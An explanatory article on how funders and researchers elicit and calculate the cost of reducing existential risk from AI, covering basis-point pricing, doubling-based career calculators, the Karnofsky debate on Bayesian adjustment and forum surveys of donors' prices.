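# Elicitation methods for estimating the cost-effectiveness of AI safety spending

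## What is being estimated, and why it has to be elicited

AI safety spending funds efforts to make advanced AI systems less likely to cause a catastrophe. It pays for technical research on understanding and controlling AI models, policy work, and training for newcomers to either. Most of it comes from a handful of philanthropic funders. Manifund, a crowdfunding platform for charitable projects, keeps a digest of these funders. Its *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) reports that the largest, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), gave $409 million in 2025 and expects to give $1 billion in 2026. The digest's figures for all funders add up to roughly $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026, with some double counting where one funder gives through another.

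AI safety spending is meant to lower the chance of catastrophe, and funders want to know how much each dollar lowers it. Nobody can measure that chance directly, so someone has to ask people for their judgement, using a set question or procedure, and turn the answers into a figure. This is called elicitation, and every published estimate of the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work depends on it at some step.

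### The quantity and its units

The quantity to estimate is the existential risk averted per dollar, which is the difference between the risk without the spending and the risk with it, divided by the amount spent.

Existential risk has no agreed meaning. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of research on how humanity might die out, uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which covers both the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential for a desirable future. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that writers disagree about which events count. The term "p(doom)", AI researchers' shorthand for their guess at the probability of an AI catastrophe, is also ambiguous, so two people who expect the same outcomes can give different figures. As Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains,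 some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

A single grant changes the risk of existential catastrophe by very little, so estimators use small units. A basis point is 0.01 percentage points. A microdoom is a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, so 100 microdooms make one basis point.

Cost per basis point can be converted to cost per life, which many readers find easier to think about. Suppose $100 million lowers the chance that everyone dies by one basis point, or 0.01 percentage points. With 8 billion people alive, that saves 8 billion × 0.0001 = 800,000 lives in expectation, at $100 million / 800,000 = $125 per life. If those people have an average of 40 years left (an illustrative figure), each life-year costs about $3.

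| Price of one basis point | Per microdoom | Per expected present life | Per life-year, at 40 years each |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $100,000 | $12.50 | $0.31 |
| $100 million | $1 million | $125 | $3.13 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $1,250 | $31.25 |
| $4 billion | $40 million | $5,000 | $125 |

The table excludes people not yet born and assumes that the catastrophe kills everyone soon. Someone whose p(doom) includes a loss of control that leaves people alive cannot use it without adjusting it. Someone who counts future generations will get vastly more lives per basis point, and how many more depends on how long and how populous they expect the future to be. These differences are a good reason to quote prices per basis point and let readers calculate the lives saved themselves.

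The conversion adds little uncertainty compared with the price that goes into it. In *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, Gregory Lewis counted mainly people alive today and estimated a mean of about $9,200 per life-year, roughly three thousand times the $3 above. Disagreement about population or life expectancy could not explain a difference that large. Lewis noted that the result depends heavily on the estimate of how much risk the extra spending removes.

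### Why no trial or track record can supply it

In medicine, a randomised trial would settle the matter. *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* (NunoSempere, 2026), which the charity evaluator SoGive commissioned some years before it was posted, compares ten ways of judging such work and rates a randomised trial as impossible, because nobody can create several worlds and try a different strategy in each. Even if somebody could, detecting a fall in risk from 10% to 9.99% by the usual statistical standards would take about 140 million Earths in each arm of the trial.

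A less ambitious trial could measure an intermediate outcome, such as whether a law passes or whether a fellowship's graduates go on to do safety research. NunoSempere suggests comparing applicants just above a fellowship's bar with those just below it. But most interventions in this field have tiny samples, and the result would still be in laws or careers, so somebody would have to judge how much each law or career reduces risk.

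History doesn't help either. A speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) contrasts ordinary economic shocks, after which output falls and then rebounds, with extinction, which allows no recovery. Nobody can observe repeated extinctions and compare how often they followed different policies. Survival is also weak evidence that a grant worked, because if the risk was 10%, the world would probably have survived with or without the grant.

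Funders do have a record of what became of their grantees. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund's staff cite $143,000 that four people gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus grew and later merged with another organisation, Resolution, which received a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving. This is good evidence that the four could spot a group other funders would later want to back. It doesn't show whether the risk from AI is any lower, and the later funder was also relying on judgement.

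### The chain of factors

Most estimates break the quantity into the same few links:

risk averted per dollar = P × T × S ÷ C

P is the probability of catastrophe if no further work is done. T, the tractability, is the share of that probability that safety work can remove. S is the share of that reduction due to this particular spending, and C is the cost. If P is 10%, T is 10%, S is one thousandth and C is $10 million, then P × T × S is 0.001%, or a tenth of a basis point. At that rate, reducing the probability of catastrophe by one basis point costs $100 million.

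Some links are much better known than others. Cost has the best data, but the figures still conflict. Manifund found that Coefficient Giving reported committing $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, while its public database shows only $324.3 million for its whole fund for AI work. Salaries are easy to find. Field size can be roughly counted, and NunoSempere cites a 2022 organisation-by-organisation count of between 100 and 800 full-time workers. There are many published guesses for P, but no agreement. Axios reports an estimate of 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, considers doom far less likely than a nuclear holocaust. T and S can be estimated only by judgement.

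For example, NunoSempere merged P and T into one guess, that the AI safety community has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2% in total. He then put the community at 300 to 10,000 people, the cost at $70,000 to $150,000 per person per year, and the average career so far at three to seven years. This gave a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. The ends of the pay range differ by a factor of about two and those of the risk range by a factor of 200, so the least informed input contributes most of the uncertainty. He chose 2% as a reasonable ceiling because he was sure the true figure was below 50%, 20%, 10% and 5%. SoGive questioned all four inputs in an added note. It suspected a larger effect, a smaller field, higher costs and much shorter careers. All of these changes except the higher costs would lower the cost per basis point.

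The same model shows why a single number, or point estimate, can mislead. NunoSempere treated each input as a distribution, so the output is also a distribution, with a median of $26.7 million per basis point and a mean of about $94 billion. The mean is far outside his own range because in a few draws the community achieves almost nothing, which makes the cost per basis point enormous. If the ratio is inverted to basis points per million dollars, the mean is 0.136, which corresponds to about $7.4 million per basis point. All three are correct summaries of the same beliefs. A donor with a fixed budget who wants to remove as much risk as possible in expectation should use the last, but someone who asks an expert for "the cost of a basis point" could get any of them. An interval, such as a range the estimator thinks has a 90% chance of containing the true value, at least shows the spread.

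His method also yields an average effect, which is the field's total achievement divided by the number of people in it. A donor needs the marginal effect, which is what one more person or dollar adds. The marginal effect is lower than the average when the best opportunities are taken first. In 2025, GiveWell, a charity evaluator that works mostly in global health, generally considered grants that were at least 8 times as cost-effective as its benchmark, while the average across all its grants was about 16 times. A marginal dollar therefore bought roughly half as much as the average dollar. Reid (2026) observes in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028* that more funding lowers the marginal figure further. Nobody has measured either number for AI safety. NunoSempere instead argues that MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, selects unusually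 talented people and so probably does at least as well as the average.

The share S also depends on a judgement about a grant's counterfactual value, which is the difference between what happens with the grant and what would have happened without it. If one donor declines, another may step in. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* makes this judgement explicit for 18 AI safety proposals. The company's AI forecaster estimated the chance that outsiders would take up each project's work if the donor gave nothing and if the donor met the whole request. For the campaign group ControlAI, the chance rose from 39% to 70%. For Timaeus, it rose from 46% to 49%, so a donor who took credit for the full 49% would overstate the grant's effect about sixteenfold.

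### What people do with the figures

The immediate users of these estimates are grantmakers. *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* puts their number at 30 to 60 worldwide and says they direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some are choosing between AI projects, and others between AI safety and causes such as malaria. Economists such as Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?*, study how much a whole society should spend.

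What a basis point of existential risk reduction is worth and what it costs are different questions, and NunoSempere suspects that mixing them up has inflated valuations. A donor who would pay $5,000 to save a life through a malaria charity should, by the same standard, be willing to pay $4 billion for a basis point. That figure is the value of a basis point, not an estimate of what one costs. Similarly, NunoSempere once estimated that good headphones were worth at least $6,000 to him, though excellent ones cost less than $500. A donor who has already decided to spend on existential risk should look for the lowest price available, whatever the value.

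To help with that, he proposed two thresholds. For the lower one, he supposed that the funders concerned with existential risk spent all their money, which he put at $3 billion to $15 billion, and thereby removed all of the risk, which he put at 7% to 30%. Each basis point would then cost about $5.4 million, and a grant cheaper than that deserves enthusiastic funding. For the upper one, he imagined a project employing 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 100% to zero. That comes to about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive. The upper threshold is more than 500 times the lower, and his own median for technical safety research falls between them, so the thresholds settle extreme cases but leave most real decisions open. The lower one is probably also out of date, since by his own reasoning it should rise as funders'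 capital grows.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

Donors to global health can look up such figures. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) lists four programmes with average costs per life saved of $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives to vaccinate infants and $5,500 for bed nets. These estimates also depend on a chain of calculations, but researchers have measured most of the inputs. In the worked example from GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023), a month's malaria medicine in Nigeria costs $1.37 and a child receives 4.4 monthly courses on average, so treating a child costs about $6. About 70% of malaria deaths fall in the high season, and the medicine cuts deaths by 46%. Combining these figures with the child death rate and some adjustments gives a cost of about $3,000 per life saved, or one death averted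 for about every 500 children treated.

GiveWell (2017) does not take its own estimates literally. The estimates include guesses about whether a programme will work as well as it did in the trial, and value judgements about how to weigh income against survival. In 2011 its staff checked a published estimate they had been relying on and found it wrong by a factor of around 100. If that can happen where trials exist, a figure for AI safety deserves much less trust.

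In *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2025, Trazzi (2025) asked for estimates of the form "$10 million to this organisation would reduce extinction risk by 0.01–0.1%", which is $1 million to $10 million per basis point. Michael Dickens replied that nobody could produce one with anything near GiveWell's rigour. He said rough estimates were possible, but the estimator would have to make up inputs that readers would dispute, and changing those inputs would radically change the result. He still thought people should make more rough estimates.

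Other replies were more about the field than the calculations. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy and earlier at GiveWell, pointed out that one study GiveWell relies on took eight years to complete and publish, while an AI research agenda can go out of fashion in a few years. She also doubted that there were enough small and mid-sized donors to use the results. Austin Chen of Manifund added that AI safety is a tight-knit field where people share impressions by word of mouth, and that publishing criticism of colleagues takes a thick skin. He also said that large funders gain little by releasing their analyses. An adviser at Longview Philanthropy said the organization does use cost-effectiveness estimates when advising donors.

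More money and more openness could remove most of the obstacles Zabel and Chen describe, but not the one Dickens describes. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher, suggested partly avoiding it by stating a worldview and then estimating what an extra million dollars does if that worldview is right. This would stop people arguing about P when they meant to argue about a charity, though T would still be a guess.

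A writer working with Manifund spent about 20 hours over a week trying to evaluate marginal donations to more than 50 organisations, and described the result in *'GiveWell for AI Safety'*. The writer produced a typology, separating work that checks whether AI models are safe to release from work that makes them safer, and a list of 13 organisations of the second kind. Six were openly seeking donations, and the writer was "pretty unsure" how to rank them. Knowing why the big funders had passed on some of them would have helped, but the funders had not published their reasons.

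*How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?* (Abramovitch and Austin [Chen], 2025) made a narrower attempt that did produce numbers. It multiplied the minutes people spent watching each channel by three weights, set by judgment, for the audience, the clarity of the message and its agreement with the estimator's values. Good channels delivered 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar. Trazzi, whose own short videos had scored 18, replied that his viewing figures were too low by a factor of ten and his costs three times too high. With his corrections, the score was 389. Abramovitch stood by the costs because he had counted unpaid time. The dispute was about viewing figures and costs, which can be measured, and no one had yet estimated how a minute of viewing affects existential risk.

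### The choices every elicitation makes

People collecting these judgements can ask for the whole quantity in a single question, or ask for each link of the chain and multiply the answers. Asking about each link shows where people disagree, but some of the values are too small to picture. NunoSempere prefers to start from the entire field's effect because he can grasp a number of that size, whereas the chance that one researcher averts a catastrophe is minute.

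The estimate can be absolute, in basis points, or relative, as when someone judges one grant to be worth five of another. Relative values are enough for ranking and don't require people to estimate tiny probabilities, but a donor can't use them to judge whether the best item on the list is worth its price. Checklist scores are even easier to collect, but NunoSempere advises against them because a project with twice the score isn't necessarily worth twice as much.

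Elicitors also choose whether to ask for a single number or an interval, and whether to ask people alone or together. For groups, NunoSempere recommends the Delphi method, in which participants write down their own estimates and reasons, read one another's reasons, and then revise. Someone who has already seen a figure of $100 million may only adjust it slightly, which psychologists call anchoring, so some procedures record each person's own number before showing them any others.

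## Calculators that ask what doubling the field would achieve

People find tractability the hardest step to quantify. In several calculators, users estimate it by entering how much of the risk would disappear if twice as many people worked on AI safety. The calculator combines this answer with the total risk and the number of people in the field to get the effect of adding one more person.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and a co-author made an early one around 2015. The Global Priorities Project, a group that studied how to choose between global problems, put it on its website as an interactive tool. It was meant for someone wondering whether to join the field, and its output was the probability that their joining would avert an existential catastrophe. The user supplied three numbers:

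- the total existential risk from developing highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that will be done
- the size of the safety research community by the time those systems exist
- the percentage of the bad scenarios that doubling the community would avert

The authors admitted that some of the three parts were tricky to estimate, but thought them more approachable than the whole probability and expected the answer to be correct to within a few orders of magnitude. One commenter objected that they were now confused about the total risk and the effect of a doubling instead of the whole probability. They later agreed that the breakdown helped, but still didn't expect to estimate the parts well. Neither side had data on whether people agree more about the three parts than about the whole.

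### From a doubling to one person

Call the risk R, the headcount N and the share of the risk that a doubling removes d. Going from N to 2N people removes R × d. If every further doubling removes the same amount, then going from N to M people removes

R × d × log₂(M ÷ N)

since log₂ counts the doublings. For one extra person, M is N + 1, and log₂(1 + 1/N) is very nearly 1 ÷ (N × ln 2), where ln 2 is about 0.693. So

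risk averted by one more person ≈ R × d ÷ (N × ln 2)

With R = 20%, d = 5% and N = 350, this is 0.01 ÷ 242.6, or about 41 microdooms. Dividing 0.01 by 350 gives 29, the average across the 350 people added by the doubling. The next person to join achieves more than that average because returns diminish with each person added.

The result is proportional to R and to d, so halving either one halves it. The headcount is easier to get wrong. The tool asked for the community's eventual size, and if the community grows from 350 people to 3,500, the same career averts 4 microdooms. A commenter objected that early work is worth more per person than late work, and that headcount near the end may be uninformative because adding people doesn't always speed up the work. The reply was that eventual size was only a convenient proxy and that the error was probably less than a factor of ten.

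The tool's developers also suggested a minimum chance of averting catastrophe. Fewer than 10 billion people are alive, and together they may have a lot of influence over the future, so someone whose chance is much lower than one in 10 billion can probably find a better use for their share of that influence. This threshold rules out very little. Forty-one microdooms, or about one in 24,000, is far above it. Even with a risk of 1%, a doubling that removes 1% of that risk and a community of 100,000, the chance is about one in 700 million, which is still above the threshold.

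The assumption that every doubling is worth the same comes from a general argument about problems of unknown difficulty. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argues that when people have very little idea how hard a problem is, their guesses about the effort required span several orders of magnitude. Suppose making AI safe could take anywhere from a thousand to a million researcher-years, and each doubling in that range is equally likely to be the one that succeeds. The range contains about ten doublings, so each has about a one in ten chance. The probability of success then rises linearly with the logarithm of effort, and the value of an extra unit of work is proportional to 1/x, where x is all the work done before the solution is needed.

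Anyone who has answered the doubling question can use this argument to check their answer. If d is 10%, difficulty spans ten doublings, or a factor of a thousand. If d is 5%, it spans twenty doublings, or a factor of a million. Someone who can't decide between a thousand and a million is therefore unsure of d by only a factor of two, which would make d one of the better-known inputs.

That is too optimistic, I think most users would find, only if they doubt that the field's effort falls inside the range at all.

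If AI safety needs a hundred times more work than anyone will ever do, or if research on today's models has no bearing on the dangerous ones, d is close to zero. Cotton-Barratt also warns that his models depend heavily on the logarithmic assumption, and that a different rate of diminishing returns could substantially change their conclusions.

His own use of the formula shows how far the inputs can vary even among colleagues. He wanted to compare safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years out, and asked researchers at his institute for ratios, which avoided absolute units:

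| Ratio | Estimates | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of AI soon to AI later | eight, from 0.17 to 1.7, after a discussion | 0.22 |
| Relevance of today's work, soon to later | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 | 1.5 |
| Total work each problem will get, later to soon | 1.4, 5, 10, 20, 30 | 10 |

Multiplying the medians gives 3.3, so extra work on the early scenario looked about three times as valuable as extra work on the later one. Multiplying the lowest answers gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Probably nobody held all the lowest or all the highest views, but Cotton-Barratt noted that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. In a second model, where work today attracts more work later, extra work on the later scenario looked about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the early one.

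An abstract on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, describes a similar but more ambitious project. The proposed model would estimate the cost-effectiveness of extra resources in AI safety. Its parameters would come from published timelines, the record of past predictions and expert elicitation, combined into a joint probability distribution.

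### How the shape of the curve sets the answer

*Microdooms averted by working on AI safety*, a 2023 forum post, has the user estimate how much risk the field would remove at some ideal size, instead of what doubling it would achieve. A curve then determines how much of that reduction to credit to the next person who joins. The post calls its models extremely naive and assumes that the risk from AI is above 20%.

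Its logarithmic model has 350 current workers, an ideal size of 100,000 and an absolute reduction of 20 percentage points, and returns 49 microdooms for one additional career. The post describes the 20 points as the decrease "between 0 and ideal size". A logarithmic curve can't start at zero, where the logarithm is minus infinity, so the calculation in effect starts from one person:

0.20 ÷ (350 × ln 100,000) ≈ 49 microdooms

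On this reading, the existing 350 people have already removed about 10 of the 20 points. A reader could easily take the question to be about what is still to come, with all 20 points lying between today's 350 people and the ideal 100,000. Then the sum is

0.20 ÷ (350 × ln(100,000 ÷ 350)) ≈ 101 microdooms

The answer doubles even though no one's beliefs about the world have changed. Two experts who both entered "20%" could mean quite different things, and the output wouldn't show the difference.

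The post's linear model gives 10 microdooms. It might look as if switching from a curve to a straight line costs a factor of five, but the linear model also uses a smaller ideal size and a smaller reduction. Holding the inputs fixed shows a much bigger effect:

| Curve | Total reduction | From and to | Next person averts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic, as posted | 20 points | 1 to 100,000 people | 49 microdooms |
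| Logarithmic | 20 points | 350 to 100,000 | 101 |
| Straight line | 20 points | 350 to 100,000 | 2 |
| Logarithmic | 10 points | 350 to 10,000 | 85 |
| Straight line, as posted | 10 points | 350 to 10,000 | 10 |

If growing the field from 350 to 100,000 people yields a benefit of 20 points, the choice of curve alone changes the result fiftyfold. A straight line spreads the benefit evenly over the 99,650 newcomers, while a logarithmic curve assigns most of it to the early ones. The doubling question partly avoids this problem because it concerns a change close to the field's present size. An estimate of the next doubling's effect gives some information about the curve near today's headcount, and respondents can make it without imagining a field of 100,000.

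The post's remaining model accounts for differences between workers. It assumes that 350 workers together remove 10 percentage points of risk and that a tenth of them account for 90% of the effect. The median worker then averts 31 microdooms, the worker at the 90th percentile averts 269, and the mean is 286. The mean is higher than the 90th percentile because a few people at the top contribute so much.

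A newcomer has to decide which of those figures applies to them. Jordan Taylor, who published a table of career estimates in 2022, argued that people with no idea where they will rank should use the mean, as if they had been picked at random from the field. A commenter replied that people usually have some idea. Someone with published research and a place on a top doctoral programme can expect more than someone without either, and whether a person could become one of the best in the field may be the most important factor in the calculation.

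The 286 is also an average effect, 10 points divided by 350 people, whereas the 49 is a marginal one, so they are compatible. On the post's logarithmic curve, the first 350 people also remove about 10 points, an average of 291 microdooms each, while the 351st averts only 49. On any logarithmic curve that starts from one person, the average effect in a field of N people is ln N times the marginal effect, or nearly six times for a field of 350.

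### Dividing by headcount

Taylor had the same difficulty with his table. He was choosing a career and wanted to know how much his opinions would have to change before AI safety stopped looking worthwhile. Each column listed a different set of beliefs about when powerful AI would arrive, how dangerous it would be, how much the safety community could do and how many people might live in the future. He concluded that the work looked unimportant only if he was confident that the field would be well staffed but very unlikely to help, and also that humanity would very probably go extinct soon anyway.

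He estimated the effect of one researcher by taking a 10% chance that the whole community would avert a disaster that would otherwise happen, and dividing it by the community's expected size. A commenter pointed out that this gives the average effect per person. A community of 500 surely has much more than half the chance of a community of 1,000, so the second 500 people add less than the first. The commenter suggested spreading the chance of success over doublings of effort, with 5–10% of the risk per doubling as a plausible rate.

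The objection is right in principle, but it barely changes the result with these numbers. Taylor credits each of N people with 10% ÷ N of the risk. The doubling formula, at 5–10%, gives the next person between 7.2% ÷ N and 14.4% ÷ N. The results are close because giving the entire field only a 10% chance is already pessimistic. The commenter had predicted results that were "pretty similar but a bit smaller". Taylor still added a correction, based on a question about what would happen if the community were half its size.

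The commenter's range has stayed in use longer than the table. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, a 2026 career calculator, uses 5% per doubling as its default and traces the figure to that comment.

Other commenters doubted that any smooth curve was suitable. One thought returns might increase over some stretches, since a whole organisation might solve a problem that no individual could. Another listed ways safety work could do harm, such as giving decision-makers a false sense of security, drawing talented people into building more capable AI, or spreading dangerous ideas. Taylor softened his text in response. In the formula, possible harm lowers d. If a doubling has a 70% chance of removing 5% of the risk and a 30% chance of adding 5%, the expected d is 2%, and the estimate falls from 41 microdooms to 16. A respondent who is asked only how much of the risk a doubling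 would avert may not think to subtract the harm.

An estimate posted in April 2026 also divides by headcount, but counts years of life. Its author spent a couple of hours on it and planned a low, a middle and a high version, then dropped the high one because it had people living for 10^100 years. The other two used these inputs:

| Input | Low | Middle |
|---|---|---|
| Life-years that could be saved | 83 billion | 500 billion |
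| Whole field's effect on the risk | 1% chance of a 1% cut | 50% chance of a 5% cut |
| Researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 |
| Years of work | 20 | 5 |
| Life-years saved per year of work | about 40 | about 1 million |

If 40 life-years count as one life, a researcher saves one life per year of work in the low version and one about every five minutes in the middle version. These estimates differ by a factor of about 25,000. Most of that spread comes from the field's effect, a guess for which the author gave no evidence and which accounts for a factor of 250. The life-years account for a factor of six, and the headcount and working time for four each.

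Correcting for the marginal effect would matter much less. On a logarithmic curve starting from one person, the correction divides the middle figure by ln 2,500, or about eight, giving one life every 40 minutes. The meaning of a "cut" in risk could matter more. The calculation multiplies the 5% by all the life-years at stake, which is correct if the risk falls by 5 percentage points. If the risk instead falls by 5% of its original level, and that level was 10%, the saving is ten times smaller.

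The author then used a figure of £2,500 per life to calculate that a researcher should earn £62.5 million a year on the middle estimate, though this measures the value of the work rather than its price.

In another online calculator, which uses neither the doubling nor the headcount, the user gives probabilities for when dangerous AI will arrive and for when researchers will work out how to make it safe. The user then estimates what share of the progress their organisation makes and how much they would speed the organisation up. If an organisation makes 5% of the progress and a new researcher speeds it up by 1%, the whole field moves 0.05% faster while they work there. The researcher changes the outcome only if the solution would otherwise have come slightly too late. The calculator's author entered guesses and got a 13% chance of doom and 30 microdooms for a career at a medium-sized organisation.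 The second figure is close to the 41 from the doubling formula, but the author claimed no very informed opinion about the inputs, so the agreement is weak evidence.

### Karnofsky's case for shrinking the estimate

The microdoom post ended by claiming that if GiveWell only wanted to save as many lives as possible, it would probably recommend almost nothing but AI safety organisations. A commenter replied with an argument that GiveWell's co-founder, Holden Karnofsky, had made twelve years earlier in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (GiveWell, 2011). Karnofsky criticised people who multiply several rough guesses together and treat the product as the expected value of a donation. He argued that even if the guesses are as likely to be too low as too high, the product needs adjusting towards a prior, which is what one would have believed without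 the estimate.

Most people would intuitively trust a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars over one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate, a beer-rating site, applied the same intuition to its rankings by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average of 3.66. Three perfect reviews then produce a score of 3.97, while 200 reviews averaging 4.75 produce 4.70.

A charity estimate has no number of reviews, so Karnofsky used the spread of the possible error instead. Suppose the prior has mean m and standard deviation s, the estimate is e, its error has standard deviation t, and both follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution. Then the adjusted estimate is an average weighted by the inverse of each variance:

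adjusted estimate = (m/s² + e/t²) ÷ (1/s² + 1/t²)

A donor might initially expect one more safety researcher to avert about 1 microdoom, with a standard deviation of 5. The doubling formula gives 41. If the donor thinks the error in that figure has a standard deviation of 41, so that the true value could easily be zero or twice as high, the adjusted estimate is 1.6 microdooms. If the error's standard deviation were 5, the adjusted estimate would be 21.

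If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the formula shrinks an estimate of X whose error is also X to X ÷ (X² + 1). An estimate of 10 becomes 0.099 and an estimate of 100 becomes 0.01, so beyond a certain point a larger estimate shrinks to a smaller result. Karnofsky used this result against "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger demands $10 and threatens a harm so vast that even a minute chance of it seems to justify paying. He thought that cutting a rough estimate by 75%, or even assuming it was 99.99% likely to be wrong, was no substitute for the adjustment.

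Karnofsky did not suggest that donors actually do this calculation. Nobody knows the average effect of a charity, or even which charities to include in the average, and BeerAdvocate's rankings changed dramatically when it changed the weight of its imaginary reviews. He trusted the intuition more than the mathematics, and used that intuition to defend GiveWell's preference for well-supported estimates over higher but less reliable ones.

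### The reply

*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* accepts that noisy estimates need adjusting, and illustrates why with an imaginary invention, the metawidget. Before any research, it has a one in 10,000 chance of being worth 100, and is otherwise worth 0 or 1 with about equal probability. An analysis gives the right answer half the time and picks one of the three values at random the other half. If the analysis gives 100, that value becomes four times as likely relative to the others, but the expected worth is still only about 0.54. Had the initial chance been one in 100, the same result would have raised the expected worth to about 4.4. The paper's disagreement with Karnofsky is therefore about how low the prior should be.

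According to the reply, his examples work only because their priors practically rule out high returns. On a normal distribution, a value ten standard deviations from the mean is about 10²² times less likely than the mean. Yet some results already observed would be nearly impossible under such a prior. Carl Shulman, whom the reply quotes, pointed out that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical spending on saving lives in rich ones. He also argued that the prior leads to an absurd conclusion, because if no charity can be immensely cost-effective, then tracking asteroids can't have been, so humanity must have no great future to protect.

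A log-normal prior, which expresses scepticism in factors of ten, gives quite different results. Suppose the donor's median guess is 1 microdoom, with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the calculator's estimate of 41 has an error of the same size. The adjusted distribution has a median of 6.4 microdooms but a mean of 24, because the high values pull the mean up. Doubling the calculator's error to two orders of magnitude lowers the mean only to about 18. But this prior is less sceptical than it looks, because its mean is already 14 before the calculator's estimate is included.

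The reply tests how much scepticism would reverse a decision by treating an estimate as either right or worthless. It cites a talk by Anna Salamon, which estimated that AI risk research saves the lives of eight people alive today per dollar, and compares this with about $1,000 per life for international aid. A donor who ignores future generations should prefer aid only if the chance that the AI estimate is right is below roughly one in 10,000. Counting future generations would make that threshold far lower.

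Less spectacular estimates are easier to overturn because the threshold is higher. At $100 million per basis point, saving the life of someone alive today costs $125. A donor who cares only about people alive today should switch to a malaria charity that saves a life for $5,000 if the AI figure has less than a one in 40 chance of being right. At $1 billion per basis point, the threshold is one in four, and a donor doesn't need an extreme prior to fall below either threshold.

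Karnofsky suggested that his conclusion would hold under any reasonable prior in which the probability of having at least a given impact falls faster than the impact rises. The reply tests this with a power law, under which a charity has a one in 1,000 chance of saving at least 1,000 lives per million dollars and a one in a million chance of saving at least 100,000. The impact rises a hundredfold while the probability falls a thousandfold, so evidence has to make up only a factor of ten. Most charities aren't trying to have an enormous effect, so identifying the ones that are provides much of that evidence.

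Karnofsky responded that he agreed with the reply's title. He thought the adjustment ruled out only existential risk charities that relied on the size of the stakes without making a strong case that they could have an impact. That leaves the two sides arguing over how strong a particular charity's case is, which the formula can't settle.

The reply also warns against double-counting, which applies directly to the doubling question. Karnofsky's formula assumes that an estimate is a measurement unaffected by prior beliefs. But a researcher who answers "5% per doubling" may have first thought of 20% and lowered it because it sounded too good to be true. A donor who then shrinks the 5% applies the same scepticism twice. Someone collecting such answers can reduce the problem by asking each person whether they have already discounted their number, and by how much.

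## Asking donors to price a hundredth of a percentage point of risk

The calculators above estimate how much risk one extra worker averts. Funders can instead decide the most they would pay to reduce risk by a basis point (0.01 percentage points), then back whatever costs less. In November 2021 Linch Zhang, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum what that maximum should be. Zhang's question was how much the effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, should be willing to spend to cut existential risk by one basis point.

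He planned to use the answer to choose research topics. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about one in a million, which is a hundredth of a basis point, and the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand, or ten basis points. If a basis point is worth $100 million, removing the whole asteroid risk is worth $1 million and removing the whole climate risk $1 billion. Researchers could skip any risk whose realistic remedies cost far more than the value of removing it.

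Zhang told respondents to assume the money came from a committed funder with plenty of cash, such as Open Philanthropy. He defined an existential catastrophe as one that permanently leaves the future of intelligent life from Earth with less than half the value it could have had.

### The answers

| Source of the figure | Price of one basis point | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Zach Stein-Perlman | $25 million to $50 million | A trade he would hesitate to make in either direction |
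| William Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | Worked back from a stated ratio between two funds |
| Linch Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | A recent change of mind about one project |
| Simon Skade | $154 million | How much the risk would rise if funders lost money |
| Oliver Habryka | About $1 billion | Gut feeling |
| Khorton, a forum user | $3.5 billion | Present lives at $5,000 each |
| Ajeya Cotra, in an interview | $20 billion | Open Philanthropy's "last dollar" work |
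| NunoSempere | $70 billion to $100 trillion | Future years of life as well |

Zhang's own answer started from a project that people had once thought not worth funding but now thought worth funding, although they had learned little new about it. Its cost per basis point therefore had to be near the funding bar. He raised the figure once because he liked the project and had probably overestimated the risk it would remove, and again because he expected the movement to have more money in future. He declined to name the project, so nobody could check the starting point.

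He was comfortable paying $100 million per basis point if the estimate was solid, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the grant couldn't wait. At $1 billion he leaned weakly against funding a project straight away, but favoured research and seed money. Far above $10 billion he was opposed. A reader asked whether he would also pay $100,000 for a thousandth of a basis point, the same rate as $100 million for a whole one. He said yes, but he didn't know how anyone could robustly estimate an effect that small, and the staff time to find and assess such a grant would be a large part of its cost.

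Habryka, a grantmaker, thought the movement was already funding projects that cost much less than $1 billion per basis point. He saw little hope of expanding them drastically at the same cost per basis point, and the movement seemed to him to have plenty of money, so he would accept the $1 billion price.

Skade turned the question round and asked how much likelier a catastrophe in the next 100 years would become if the movement lost part of its money, which he took to be $50 billion. The last column below follows from his answers:

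| Money lost | Risk over 100 years | Price of a basis point within that step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | |
| $2 billion | 10.13% | $154 million |
| $5 billion | 10.35% | $136 million |
| $10 billion | 10.8% | $111 million |
| $20 billion | 12% | $83 million |
| $50 billion | 17% | $60 million |

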